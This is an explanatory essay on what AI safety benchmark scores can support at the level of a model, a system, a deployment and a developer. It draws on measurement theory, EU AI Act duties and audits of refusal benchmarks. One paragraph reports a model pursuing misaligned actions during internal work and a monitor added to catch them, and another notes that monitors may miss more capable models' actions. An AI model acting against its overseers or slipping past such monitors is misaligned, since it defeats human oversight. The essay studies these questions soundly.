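# Validating safety benchmark scores for models, developers and deployments

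## What a safety score can describe: models, systems, deployments and developers

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to compare AI models on some aspect of safety, such as whether they refuse to help with crimes. The result is usually one number. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators use them to judge the model, the systems built on it, its deployments and its developer.

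Suppose a model refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests, for a score of 94%. One reader concludes that the model refuses most harmful requests, another that a product built on it is safe to sell, a third that the product poses no danger to a hospital's patients, and a fourth that the model's developer takes safety seriously. Only the first conclusion is close to what the test measured. The others may well be true, but the test is weak evidence for them.

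### One model in two products

Suppose the company sells access to its model through an API, which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. One customer uses it to build a coding tool, and another a chatbot that answers health questions for a hospital's patients.

The model is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces, and both products use the same one. A system is the model together with everything the firm adds to it: a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), filters, settings, tools, and a scaffold, which is software that splits up a task, calls the tools and passes text between steps. The coding tool has an elaborate scaffold and can run commands on the user's machine, while the chatbot has hardly any scaffold and can only reply to messages.

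A deployment is a system in use by particular people for a particular purpose under particular oversight. For example, an engineer at a bank may read every change a coding tool proposes before it goes live, while a freelancer lets the same tool push changes overnight, unread. These are two deployments of the same system, and the second is riskier. The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system into use, such as a bank or hospital, and may also be the developer. People read safety scores at four levels: model, system, deployment and developer.

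The distinction between a model and a system is familiar from older uses of AI. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of parking, where testing an object-recognition model is not enough to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe, because the vehicle must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. The law makes related but different distinctions. The EU AI Act separates a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, as the forum essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* explains. Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems separate duties, including competent human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs. Because the Act's provider develops a *system*, a software firm that builds one on somebody else's model may count as a provider without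 having trained a model itself.

Nobody can test a model's weights in isolation. To get any answer, a tester needs a prompt format and some settings, and often has to go through the developer's API and any filters behind it. A "model score" is therefore a score for the model in a minimal system, and testers hope the rest of that system has little effect on the score.

### How a benchmark score comes about

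Each test prompt or task is an item. The tester sends the item to the model and records the response. A judge, which may be a human rater or another language model with written instructions, marks the response safe (1) or unsafe (0). The score is the average mark. With $n$ items, where $x_i$ is an item, $f(x_i)$ the model's response and $j$ the judge's mark:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j(x_i, f(x_i))$$

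This adapts the formula that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives for predictive benchmarks, where a metric compares the model's prediction with a label that the benchmark's makers fixed beforehand. A refusal benchmark often has no such label, so its score depends much more on the judge. Changing the judge can change $S$ even when the model stays the same. Some projects, including HELM Safety, then average scores across several benchmarks.

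The score $S$ on those 1,000 requests is meant to estimate the average mark the model would get over the whole population of requests they came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify this estimate: the items are independent of the model (for instance, the developer did not train on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. If all three hold, the 94% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With 100 items, the margin would be nearly 5 points.

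That margin covers only the chance involved in drawing items from a pool of similar ones. It does not measure how closely the items resemble what patients type into a hospital chatbot, and a larger $n$ does not make them more representative.

### What validity belongs to

Reliability is how consistent a score would be if someone repeated the measurement with other items, raters or conditions. The construct is the attribute that the score is supposed to measure, in this case the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A reliable score can still measure the wrong construct. For example, a judge that marked every polite answer as safe would produce very repeatable scores that measured politeness instead of refusal.

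The textbook chapter *Validity* acknowledges that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate. The dominant view goes back to Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he wrote that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean. He reasoned that a score depends on who is responding and in what context, as well as on the test items, so evidence is always needed to establish whether its meaning carries over to other groups and settings.

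Messick also named two ways a score can go wrong. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as when every harmful request is in English and states its purpose openly. Or something irrelevant to the construct may affect the scores. A model that refused any message containing the word "kill" would do well on requests about murder without recognising harm, and it would also refuse to help a programmer kill a stuck process.

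Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. The procedure is to write down the claim and every inference and assumption that leads to it from the responses, then ask how plausible each one is. Kane states explicitly that, as a consequence, support for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of it. The hospital might be right that the model refuses about 94% of requests like those in the benchmark, and still be wrong to skip its own testing for that reason.

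Image classification shows how the same scores can support one claim but not another. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare vision models. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. The old scores were therefore good evidence of which models were better, but not of the error rates to expect on new photographs.

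In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that all this puts validity in the wrong place. They consider a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. McCullough (2017), in a blog post on the idea titled *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, describes how measuring devices can fall short. Sometimes the trait surely exists but may not be what changes the reading. In other cases it is unclear whether the trait exists, and if it doesn't, no device can measure it.

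This disagreement is about more than wording. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) argue in *The end of construct validity* that if validity means an interpretation is supported, then old measures of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, were valid until the theory collapsed and invalid afterwards. They consider this absurd. A follower of Kane can probably accept it, since new evidence does change how well a claim is supported.

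It is still useful to ask whether a real attribute causes a safety score. A tendency to refuse is plausibly a real attribute of a model. If scores rise when developers train it in and fall when someone else trains it out, then something in the weights affects the scores. "Safety" as a whole is a much less plausible attribute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus even on what makes a research topic part of AI safety, let alone on a single quantity that a model might have more or less of. It is also hard to say what the attribute of a developer would be. Care, budget and willingness to delay a release could each affect a refusal score, but so could a decision to train hard on refusals and little else.

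Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary: Borsboom's describes what has to exist, and Kane's describes how to justify an inference. That seems right, and it helps when the same score is used for claims at different levels. If validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, the same 94% score can be valid for a claim about the model and invalid for a claim about the hospital. Some of the evidence must then address Borsboom's question of whether the property being measured exists.

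### Where safety resides

A more radical worry is that no model score can measure safety, because models are not the kind of thing that is safe or unsafe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in Normal Tech in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets someone to click on a link or open an attachment. The email's text is ordinary, such as a mention of a deadline and a request to open the attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model isn't shown, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

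Suppose a share $q$ of the people who send a given text mean harm, and the model, seeing only the text, refuses it with probability $r$. Then a share $q(1-r)$ of the requests are harmful and get through, and a share $(1-q)r$ are innocent and are refused. Unless $q$ is 0 or 1, no value of $r$ makes both shares zero. For example, if one sender in a hundred is a phisher and the rest are writing newsletters, refusing every request stops the phisher but also turns away the other 99 people.

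Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology, where most of what an attacker needs to ask is general laboratory science, and about disinformation, where an adversary can have the model summarise true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material (in the algebra, $q$ is 1). They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine who consented. They also grant that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on flawed medical advice. So even if their argument is right, a model-level test is still valuable for the health chatbot,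 where a wrong answer about a dose may be a bigger danger than a malicious patient.

The argument shows that a refusal rate does not measure the rate of harm from misuse, because the harm depends on facts outside the text. It does not rule out that models have safety-relevant properties. Its central premise also holds better for some systems than for others. A chatbot may see four lines from a stranger, while a coding tool may see a whole codebase and a week of earlier requests. With more context, a system can distinguish more of the phishers from the marketers, although an adversary can withhold that context.

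In a May 2024 reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to apply safety measures to the model itself and sometimes to the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. This is sensible, but it addresses where to put a safeguard rather than what a score describes. Training a model to refuse can be worthwhile even if we can learn little about any one product from the refusal rate. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming (paying people to attack a model and find its weaknesses) and alignment work are not useless.

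In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen a model pursue misaligned actions during long-running internal work and had added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments where this had happened. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because the environments were chosen for past misbehavior, the result doesn't estimate how often misaligned actions occur in ordinary use. But it does separate two quantities that a single safety score would combine: how often the model attempts a misaligned action, which is evidence about the model, and how often an attempt gets past the monitor, which is evidence about the system.

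A law teacher, commenting under the essay at Normal Tech, raised a different objection: societies regulate aeroplanes and drugs for their own properties, whatever terrorists or addicts may do with them. Safety engineers would agree, but would add that an aeroplane is approved for a stated kind of use. In aviation and similar fields, developers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined operating environment.

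McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this tradition downstream safety. It starts from hazards in a context of use and works back to the faults that could cause them. AI developers mostly practise what the paper calls upstream safety, testing a general model for dangerous capabilities and harmful outputs before anyone knows where it will be used. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the people at risk are frail and move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force of the robot's grip. In a factory, maintenance staff are at risk, and the best control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

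The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. McDermid and colleagues note that downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while upstream evaluations report jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) succeeding tens of percent of the time. They add that whether such a jailbreak rate is unacceptable depends on the context. For example, suppose the invented model, which fails on 6% of harmful requests, fails at the same rate in both products. If one message in 100,000 to the hospital chatbot is a harmful request, the chatbot gives a harmful answer about 0.6 times per million messages. If one message in 100 to a public coding tool is a harmful request, the figure is 600 per million, a thousand times higher for the same score.

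A developer would probably struggle to test a general-purpose model for every possible use before deployment. Car makers have tried something similar with components. The standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a component "out of context". McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on one such component, an electric motor, found this harder than analysing an actual design, because the motor might sit on one axle or at each wheel and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor has arrangements.

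They would rather have upstream results inform downstream analysis. When testers find a weakness in the model, the deployer can then ask whether it could occur in their product and what effect it would have. Upstream knowledge is especially valuable for failures that several products share. If the coding tool's safety filter runs on the same model as the tool, one weakness may cause both to fail. Even two different models will probably have similar limitations if they were trained on the same data.

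McDermid and colleagues sketch a full safety case in four modules, covering the general-purpose model, any model trained for a specific purpose, the wider system with its monitoring and human oversight, and the ethics of the whole. Each module needs its own evidence, because inferences that are sound at neighbouring levels may not be sound when combined. None of the modules covers the developer. Messick's principles allow a score to describe an institution, and his example is a school's dropout rate. But a dropout rate counts the school's own pupils, whereas the 94% comes from a single model, and the developer may have released others.

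## Stating the claim and choosing the level it is about

Nobody can check the claim that a chatbot is "safe", because no observation would contradict it. A hospital using the chatbot could instead claim that over the next six months, fewer than one in 1,000 of its answers about medicines will contain an error that could injure a patient. If that claim were false, a pharmacist could show it by reading enough of the answers.

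*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a procedure for writing such claims down in five fields: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. An evaluator fills in the fields once for what the test covered and again for the claim someone wants to make, then compares the two records field by field. The population has to be a rule for deciding which cases count, because a label such as "medical questions" could fit both records even when they cover different cases. The period includes the version of the system as well as the dates.

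For the invented model that refused 940 of 1,000 harmful requests, the comparison might look like this:

| Field | What the benchmark covered | What the hospital wants to assert |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, with a bare prompt and no filters | The chatbot, with its system prompt, its filters and any staff who check its answers |
| Population | Harmful requests that the benchmark's makers wrote | Every question about medicines that patients send |
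| Conditions | One message at a time, default settings, a language model as judge | Conversations of any length, in whatever language patients use |
| Outcome | Share of requests the model refuses | Share of answers with an error that could injure a patient |
| Period | One version of the model, on the day of the test | The next six months, including any updates |

All five fields differ, and each difference needs either evidence that it is harmless or a measurement of its effect. Some differences are easy to address. For example, the hospital can address the difference in period by staying on one version of the model and retesting after any update. The difference in outcome is much harder to address because a refusal rate has no obvious connection with wrong doses, and the hospital would do better to run a different test.

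The object field mostly determines whether a claim is about the model, the system or the deployment. Reynolds's examples cover only these three, but the fields also work for claims about a developer. The object is then the company, and the population might be all the models it has released. In that case, the 94% describes one member of the population.

Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why the records must be so specific. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date would not help anyone choose between the two. Similarly, the 940 refusals fit the description "refuses harmful requests", but may also fit "refuses harmful requests that are in English and state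 their purpose". Refusals on another 10,000 items in the same style would fit both descriptions. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the language or hide the purpose.

### Measurable outcomes and abstract ones

The outcome field takes the most care, because people often want to assert something that no test measures directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can observe, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook (a criterion), but much weaker evidence that it has human-level mathematical reasoning (a construct).

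The evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured. For every claim, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the test items cover the relevant content and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different criterion from the one tested, the most important evidence is that the test score predicts that criterion. If the claim is about a construct, the evaluator also has to show that the score agrees with other measures of the construct and does not simply reflect something else, such as memory.

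Salaudeen and colleagues assess three claims about what GPQA scores show, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The most modest claim is that a system can answer such questions, which needs evidence that the questions cover the three sciences and that the result holds when the format changes. The claim that the system can answer scientific questions in general needs a comparison of GPQA scores with an outside standard, such as real graduate exams. The claim that it has general reasoning ability needs the most evidence, including a way to separate reasoning from specialised knowledge. The researchers call their grades for these claims subjective, but it is hard to dispute that the broader claims need more evidence.

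"Refuses requests like these" and "rarely gives a wrong dose" are criteria, while "harmless" is a construct. The hospital can often avoid the construct. If a benchmark score reliably predicted dosing errors across many chatbots, the hospital could use it to choose a chatbot without settling what the score measures. But a correlation that nobody understands may stop holding when developers change how they train their models, so it needs regular rechecking.

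The strength of evidence needed also depends on the potential harm. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the same claim with the same evidence can justify going ahead in one setting and holding back in another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on their paper, reduces the framework to asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. The brief focuses on capability claims but says the framework also applies to claims about risks.

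### Joining two studies

A deployer often has two good studies and wants to combine them. Reynolds's non-composition principle warns that good evidence for each of two inferences may not be good evidence for the two in sequence:

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $\text{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for inference $C$ is sufficient for its declared use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ means inference $C_1$ followed by inference $C_2$.

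Sometimes neither study covers the step that fails. Reynolds imagines a model that correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the tester supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures could be true while a fifth of the finished memos are seriously wrong, because the tool may fail to find a controlling authority (a source the answer has to follow) on 20% of requests. The benchmark involved no searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, so neither study would reveal the omission, and multiplying 90% by 99% would not measure the accuracy of the memos.

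In other cases the studies do meet, but the support still fails to carry across. Suppose both cover the same systems and the same requests, and both count the same defects in drafts. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the state of a draft and $Z$ the state of the final memo after review. Then:

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

A study of reviewers usually estimates $P(Z \mid D)$, without conditioning on $B$. That estimate can replace the term in the equation if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether review will succeed. Reynolds suggests how this condition could fail. Weaker systems may mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch, while stronger ones may mostly leave out authorities.

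A catch rate averaged over several systems can be wrong for each of them. Suppose that, per 1,000 requests, a weak system produces 200 defective drafts and reviewers catch 98% of them, which leaves 4. A strong system produces only 40, but reviewers catch half, which leaves 20. Over both systems, reviewers catch 216 of 240 defects, or 90%. Applying that 90% to each system would predict 20 remaining defects for the weak system and 4 for the strong one, the reverse of the true counts. If a monitor catches most misaligned actions on average, that average could be misleading in the same way if the actions of more capable models are harder to spot.

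Reynolds accepts the possible objection that "defect" was too coarse and that counting omissions separately would have revealed a mismatch between the studies, but he replies that the two failures still call for different work. Comparing two written records is largely clerical, whereas only someone who understands legal research would suspect that reviewers miss omissions. Counting omissions separately also depends on whether the original study recorded which kind of defect each draft had.

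A more general objection is that Kane already covers all this, since his procedure requires every inference and assumption to be written down. Reynolds concedes that an argument meeting Kane's standard would include the assumptions connecting its parts. But he answers that Kane's rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link assumes the links form a chain. In AI that is often doubtful, because a developer, an outside tester and a hospital may each run a study that somebody else later puts together. This modest defence seems right, and the five fields are best seen as a checklist for applying Kane to evidence from several sources. Nobody yet knows whether the checklist improves decisions, and Reynolds proposes comparing evaluators who use it with evaluators who don't.

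### A worked example from legal research

Reynolds works through an invented case in which a developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model. An employment-law firm in Ontario is considering a product that uses the model to search the firm's legal database and draft one-page memos. The memos would answer two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should reasonably get. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

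In Reynolds's account, the argument from the benchmark to the firm's decision has seven steps. The first three extend the results from the benchmark's questions to more questions of the same kind, then to drafts on the firm's own requests, and then to memos after review. The next three assume that results will hold when a search returns irrelevant cases, when the request is of the other type, and when the model or database changes. The last step goes from error rates to a decision to permit use of the product, and that decision also depends on costs, professional duties and the alternatives.

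The firm takes 200 past requests of each type, each from a different client's file. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo should cite. The firm also sets its decision rule in advance. It will accept a claim only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of defective memos after review is below 3% and every citation in the final memos can be traced. It will reject the claim if the lower bound is above 3% or any citation in a final memo cannot be traced. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

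| Request type and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary results | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary results | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

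Only 1% of the memos in the unresolved row were defective, but the upper bound was 3.11%, just over the limit. The firm can collect more cases of that kind to narrow the interval, but it can't pool them with the ordinary ones, because the claim is about searches that return irrelevant cases. Similarly, good results on termination clauses don't support the claim about notice, although both fall under employment law. Even for the supported claim, finding no untraceable citations in 200 memos is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

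The study also does not confirm the developer's benchmark. The firm tested one product, so the benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests and cannot explain why some memos failed. To test whether the score predicts errors, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores made fewer mistakes. The study instead replaces the benchmark with direct evidence, though the score may still help a firm choose which products to try.

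A small firm may not be able to afford a study like this. Reynolds suggests it could check a modest number of closed files and run the product alongside ordinary work for a while, without letting the drafts affect what clients receive. This would support a narrower permission, and rare failures would still be listed as unknown.

### Inferences between groups and their members

The hospital and the law firm both had to draw conclusions about something built around a model from evidence about the model itself. Claims about a developer require a different kind of inference, between a group and its members. Social scientists have known for decades that a pattern in one may be absent or reversed in the other.

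The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used data from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with about 3% of those born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine larger regions. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in places where the native-born population was more literate.

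For race and illiteracy the direction stayed the same but the size changed greatly. The correlation was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the nine regions. The reason is that a state's figures give only its totals, such as how many residents were immigrants and how many were illiterate. They leave open how many were both, and many different answers fit the same totals. Robinson expressed the relation as:

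$$r_e = k_1 r - k_2 r_w$$

where $r_e$ is the correlation between areas, $r$ the correlation over all individuals and $r_w$ the average correlation within areas. The weights $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. Robinson concluded that researchers can't use the correlation between areas as a substitute for the one between individuals.

The ecological fallacy is inferring facts about the members of a group from figures for the group as a whole. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, describes both this and the opposite mistake, the atomistic fallacy, in which someone assumes that an association found between individuals also holds between groups or organisations.

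Both mistakes are easy to make with safety scores. Suppose that among one developer's models, those with higher refusal rates are involved in fewer incidents of misuse. Concluding that developers with higher refusal rates also have fewer incidents would be an atomistic fallacy, because the developer with the highest rate might also have the most users, and so the most incidents. Someone who compared only the developers might then commit an ecological fallacy by concluding that refusal training makes a model more dangerous.

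A model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual items change. Reynolds describes data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark items and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while individual items typically moved by nearly seven, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. A model could likewise refuse 940 requests both before and after an update, but stop refusing 30 about weapons and start refusing 30 about insults. A steady score can also conceal a serious failure that both versions share. If a developer publishes only the average, its customers can't check for either problem.

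Some legal-research vendors made an error in the other direction, from a part to the whole. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products drew on databases of genuine legal texts, but researchers later found that the products did hallucinate. The vendors' reasoning failed for a similar reason, although a database is part of a product in a different sense than a resident is part of a state. Their claim was about the products' output, which nobody had observed.

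### What moving a score up a level requires

Schools have long had a version of this problem, since officials test pupils to judge classes, schools and districts. But Zumbo, Maggino and Forer point out in *Validating Subjective Measures* that the standard validation methods were designed for differences between individuals. Evidence that a questionnaire distinguishes between children may not show that its average score distinguishes between neighbourhoods.

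Forer (2009), in *Validation of multilevel constructs*, checked this for the Early Development Instrument, a questionnaire on which teachers rate how ready young children are for school. For individual children, the items in each scale behaved as measures of one thing. When Forer averaged the ratings by class and by neighbourhood, this no longer held for the physical and emotional development scales. Teachers or classrooms also accounted for 19% to 25% of the variation in scores, so a class's average partly reflected who had done the rating.

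Anyone who wants to move a score up a level therefore has to say what the attribute means for the group and check that the items still measure it there. They also have to show that groups differ and that the differences don't come from the raters. The last requirement is hard to meet when each AI company marks its own models with its own judge, because a high score could come from either a safe company or a lenient judge. Using one judge for every company's models would remove that ambiguity.

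### The least evidence for common claims

The claims that people most often make about AI safety differ both in level and in how much evidence they need:

| Claim | Level | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do this dangerous task" | Model, with a stated scaffold and tools | Successes that an expert has verified and testers can repeat |
| "It refuses harmful requests" | Model, or system if filters are on | Refusal rate on new requests from a stated population, with a margin of error and a check on the judge |
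| "The coding tool won't delete users' files" | System | Tests of the complete tool, with its real permissions, including attempts to provoke a deletion |
| "It is safe for patients" | Deployment | A sample of patients' actual conversations, scored for harm after any staff review, against a limit fixed in advance |
| "It is a careful company" | Developer | A definition of "careful", results from several releases, and records of what the company did when tests went badly |

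The claim about dangerous tasks is unusual because a few examples can prove it. Showing that a model can't do these tasks is much harder. A model may fail a test because the testers used poor prompts or lacked the right tools, so they need evidence that they seriously tried to make it succeed. The claim about patients needs direct evidence because, as in the law firm's case, the whole arrangement produces the outcome, not the model alone.

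The table also shows who has to supply the evidence. A developer can describe its tests, publish results item by item and announce when a model changes, but only the hospital can sample its patients' messages and find out whether staff notice errors. Reynolds argues that if nobody can gather the evidence for a claim, the argument for it is defective.

### The levels in current law

The EU AI Act divides duties roughly by level. At the model level, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to document its testing and give information to firms that build systems on it since August 2025. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models as posing systemic risk, and they warn that the classification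 may become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture that risk.

At the system level, the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand to suit its intended purpose. A hospital tool that triages emergency patients would count as high-risk, while a chatbot that answers general questions might not. At the deployment level, the hospital has its own duties under Article 26, which a good evaluation of the underlying model does not fulfil. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, a hospital that wants evidence about its own deployment will often have to gather it without being legally required to.

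Some legal duties concern the developer's conduct. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack, and a company could fail at both while its model kept a refusal rate of 94%. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of developers. To judge whether a company was careful, an auditor would need its incident reports, its release decisions and its record of following its own safety policy. A benchmark score could show how one model behaved, but it would leave most of the developer's conduct unexamined.

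## Checking a score as a measure of the model

Claims about the model itself are the most modest ones made from a safety benchmark, and even these can fail. For example, a benchmark can support the claim that one model refuses harmful requests more reliably than another only if its items cover harmful requests reasonably well, the models differ on those items, and a single tendency to refuse accounts for most of the passes and failures. The score should also agree with other tests of refusal, differ from tests of other attributes, and be precise enough to separate the two models. It makes sense to check these conditions in that order, because a margin of error is of little use for a score that mixes several attributes.

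### Content coverage

The first check is mostly reading. An evaluator lists the kinds of request the claim covers, sorts the items into those kinds, and looks for gaps and odd proportions. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Of these, 199 are direct requests, 99 put the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright therefore counts for a quarter of the score, nearly twice as much as chemical and biological harm, which has 56 items. Someone who reads the score as a measure of refusing dangerous requests probably doesn't expect copyright to count for so much.

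Most safety benchmarks are narrow in other ways too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only already well-known risks, usually with fixed prompts, and 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges. 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. Under a pass-or-fail rate, writing a crude insult lowers a model's score as much as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative, but coding errors are unlikely to explain an imbalance this large.

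Gaps also arise from how benchmark makers collect items. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Requests that researchers invent for a refusal benchmark could be similarly unrepresentative, for instance because they are blunter than real ones.

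Bean and colleagues also report that 78.2% of the papers define what they measure, but that nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", are contested. Without an agreed definition, two evaluators can look at the same items and disagree about whether anything is missing.

### Room left to tell models apart

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. In an audit published in October 2026, Stewart and colleagues examined whether HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard that averages scores from five benchmarks, measures what they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. Saturation was the first problem they found. Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure harmful refusal. On three of those (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the 81 audited models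 had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The models differed enough for the auditors to go further only on HarmBench, where the average was 67%.

The invented model that refused 940 of 1,000 requests would be about average on the three saturated datasets and well above average on HarmBench. A score of 94% therefore means little without other models' scores on the same dataset.

Item response theory explains why saturated items are so uninformative. It is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the table of passes and failures. In the version that researchers most often fit to benchmarks, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is:

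$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, which on a refusal benchmark means how strongly it tends to refuse. The item has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The chance of a pass depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty, and discrimination sets how sharply the chance changes with that gap. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. If the discrimination is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so the item hardly separates them.

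The amount of statistical information that an item provides about a model's ability is:

$$I_j(\theta_i) = a_j^2\, P_{ij}\,(1 - P_{ij})$$

A test item provides the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of passing it. An item that the model has a 94% chance of passing provides less than a quarter as much, so a tester needs more than four times as many such items for the same precision. This problem is common on safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial ceiling effects, and discrimination that varies widely between benchmarks.

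The three saturated datasets still show that most of these models refuse most of the requests in them, and they may still distinguish weaker models. But they can't support a claim that one leading model refuses more reliably than another. Researchers often keep using saturated benchmarks anyway. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic language that could no longer separate versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024.

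Two models with the same plain score (the share of items passed) can get different estimates of ability $\theta$ if they fail on items with different discriminations (*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, 2025). A hospital that wants to know what share of harmful requests a model refuses needs the plain score. Ability is more useful for comparing models and for finding out what a benchmark measures.

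### The number of dimensions

Suppose two models each pass 300 of the 398 HarmBench items, a score of 75%. The first passes all 100 copyright items and 200 of the other 298 (67%). The second passes 20 copyright items and 280 of the others (94%). If real models differ like this, the total score mixes at least two attributes, and a ranking based on it can put the wrong model first.

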